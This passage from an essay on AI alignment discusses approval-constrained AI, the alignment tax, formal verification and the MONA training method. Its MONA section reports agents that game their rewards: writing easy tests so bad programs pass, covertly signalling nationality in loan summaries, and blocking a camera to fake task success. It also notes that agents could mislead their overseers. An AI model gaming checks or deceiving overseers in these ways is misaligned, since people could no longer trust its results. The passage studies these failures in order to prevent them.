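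He says he mostly states these disagreements without argument, so they show where the two positions differ more than they settle which is right. Since then, people and proof checkers have confirmed mathematical results that nobody had managed to find, which supports his view of checking in mathematics. It is less clear that people could check a plan to prevent other developers from building dangerous AI, because no exact checker exists for one and its success depends on how governments and companies react.

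### Unlikely success from moves that people approve

Limiting an AI to actions that humans are likely to take does not necessarily rule out a cure for cancer, because a series of likely steps can add up to a very unlikely plan. A version of the complaint common in online forums holds that people are very unlikely to cure cancer, so nobody can demand a cure from an AI and also restrict it to likely actions. As the quantilizer calculations showed, this is true when a whole plan is treated as one action.

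In a proposal by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, the AI works in short stages. At each stage it looks for a strategy whose result the user would judge good, but which the user would need luck to find alone. A commenter on the proposal first objected that chess programs win partly by making moves that people think are bad, but then suggested that a program might beat every human in some group while making only moves that the group recognised as good. If a player had an even chance of finding each of 40 such moves, the chance of finding them all would be about one in a trillion.

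Jacob and colleagues built programs that stay close to human play yet easily beat programs that only imitate people, which gives some support to the view that the loss is acceptable. But the imitators were weak opponents, and the moves people make aren't always moves they judge to be good.

The commenter worried that people might approve a move for the wrong reason. A player might approve a quiet defensive move without noticing that it prepares an attack ten moves later. This is a pleasant surprise in chess, but the player has approved a plan without understanding it. The commenter suspected that when a program is far better than people, a large share of the moves that both rate highly would have purposes that people had missed. Requiring approval would then limit how strange each move looks, but not what the moves achieve together.

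A reply in the same discussion pointed out that the AI in Kosoy's proposal tries only to make the user's judgment at the end of each stage as favourable as possible, and isn't steering towards a distant goal of its own. The commenter accepted this, but noted that it relies heavily on the user's judgment. The reply also conceded that such a program would play worse than an unconstrained one, but suggested that it might still be good enough.

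### The alignment tax

A constrained system may be good enough for its users and still lose to a rival. This disadvantage is usually called the *alignment tax*. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The forum entry *Alignment Tax* includes lost performance as well as money. The tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum where alignment removes all the performance and people have to choose between an unaligned system and none. In the example, the tax is 40%.

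Competition makes developers less willing to accept this loss. Suppose a developer keeps the whole yield but would bear only 1% of the damage from a failure, or 100 instead of 10,000. Its break-even chance of failure is 40/200, or 20%, about fifty times the figure for society as a whole. The developer could rationally deploy a system that everyone else would be right to forbid, even if they all agreed with the developer about the risk.

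A constant loss in performance can also become a growing gap if AI helps to build better AI. If an unconstrained developer's systems improve by 10% a month and a constrained developer's by 6%, starting from the same level, the first developer's systems will be nearly four times as capable after three years. But this assumes that the constraint slows AI research. A developer might let its systems write and test software freely in isolation while restricting what they do in hospitals or power grids, in which case the constraint would do little to slow that research. It could also adopt a rival's bold ideas after they had worked, since each success adds to the data.

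Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach would spread the cost over time. Suppose safety tests cost 20 units for every new system, while formal specifications and a verifier cost 400 units once and 2 more for each system. The formal approach is then cheaper in total from the 23rd system onwards. This reduces the cost of showing that a system is safe, but the constraint still excludes the same solutions.

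They also suggest that proofs could help rivals accept the same limits. Countries have signed nuclear treaties partly because each could check what the others were doing. Similarly, a developer could prove to its rivals that its system meets an agreed specification, so they wouldn't have to take its word for it. If every major developer accepted the limits, none would fall behind the others by doing so. It would still be difficult to make sure that nobody was secretly running another system without a proof.

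Opinions differ on whether such an agreement is realistic. Bengio thinks economic and military pressure will probably continue to speed up development even with treaties. Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the leading companies would only buy time unless progress in computing also stopped worldwide. Christiano agrees that stopping development is a difficult political problem, but thinks Yudkowsky underestimates the chance of success through ordinary policy. These are disagreements about R in the calculation, and no experiment on proteins or game players can resolve them.

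### Restricting actions but not ideas

A middle course is to restrict a system's actions in the world but not its search for ideas. Bengio wants his AI to explore unusual theories rather than take unusual actions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI whose knowledge is limited to mathematics and computer science and which can do nothing except add proved statements to a formal library. It could try any proof, however unfamiliar, because a proof checker controls what enters the library.

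An agent that acts in the world needs some other control. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested one at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every reward that follows it. An agent can thus learn a move that pays off much later, but it can also learn to tamper with its own evaluation and collect the reward afterwards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead gives each action a credit of

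(immediate reward) + (overseer's approval).

The approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what happens afterward. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful. The agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that would benefit it at a later step, even if the overseer would never detect the trick.

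Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks.

| Task | What agents learned with ordinary training | What agents learned with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write easy tests that bad programs pass | To write programs that do better on hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hint at nationality through the summary's tone | To decide without using nationality |
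| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | To block the camera and push in two blocks | To push in one block |

On the first two tasks, the agents were language models, and both methods used the same feedback. On the programming task, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The ordinary agents had earned their extra reward with easy tests, so some of MONA's apparent loss in performance was not real. Part of the unconstrained system's 100 in the break-even example might also come from exploiting errors in the score.

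In the loan task, the researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the ordinary agents scored higher by using it. The loss of accuracy was real, but the rule against using nationality was meant to cause it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for the camera task from the original team's published data. With ordinary training, a neural network cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and succeeded in 99.9%.

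None of the three tasks needed a solution that people would fail to recognise. For tasks that do, Farquhar and colleagues expect a loss, writing that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve. Suppose an overseer expects to win 60% of games after an ordinary move and 40% after move 37, because they wouldn't know how to follow it up. MONA trains the agent to play the ordinary move, even if the agent itself would win 90% of games after move 37.

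The agent can still surpass the overseer. If the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best next step and the expert may not. If the approval reflects the best possible play from then on, the agent's policy is optimal. MONA's constraint loss therefore comes from the limits of the overseer's foresight. MONA is an imperfect example of the middle course because it limits which plans an agent learns to use as well as which ones it carries out.

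Better forecasts would let the overseer approve a wider range of plans. In the safest method, the overseer judges whether an action would help them complete the task personally. In a more permissive one, the overseer judges how useful the action would be if the agent continued, and could also consult a research team or a prediction market. But if approval depends on real outcomes, the incentive to cheat returns. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made, the agent went back to hinting at nationality. Approval based entirely on what the agent achieves would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a serious limitation for discovery, because strange ideas often prove themselves through unexpected results.

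Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one may also hurt performance. In Heath's best run with a learned overseer, the agent never cheated on the camera task but completed it as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with around a million in the original work, so the agent may simply have needed more training.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. They developed it for much more capable systems, whose mistakes people might be unable to detect or reverse. They expect the potential harm from failure to grow until reducing that risk justifies losing moves like move 37.

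Even then, MONA wouldn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as misleading the overseer about what an action will do. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps short enough for people to judge each one. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a system much smarter than people could probably do harm just by producing text for them to read, so even a system that only suggests ideas is acting on the world. A proof checker avoids this problem because persuasive text doesn't affect its result, and a laboratory test of a protein largely avoids it too. If nobody can test a plan on a small scale, people would have to rely on the system's own explanation, and letting the system search freely for ideas would bring back much of the risk that limiting its actions was meant to remove.
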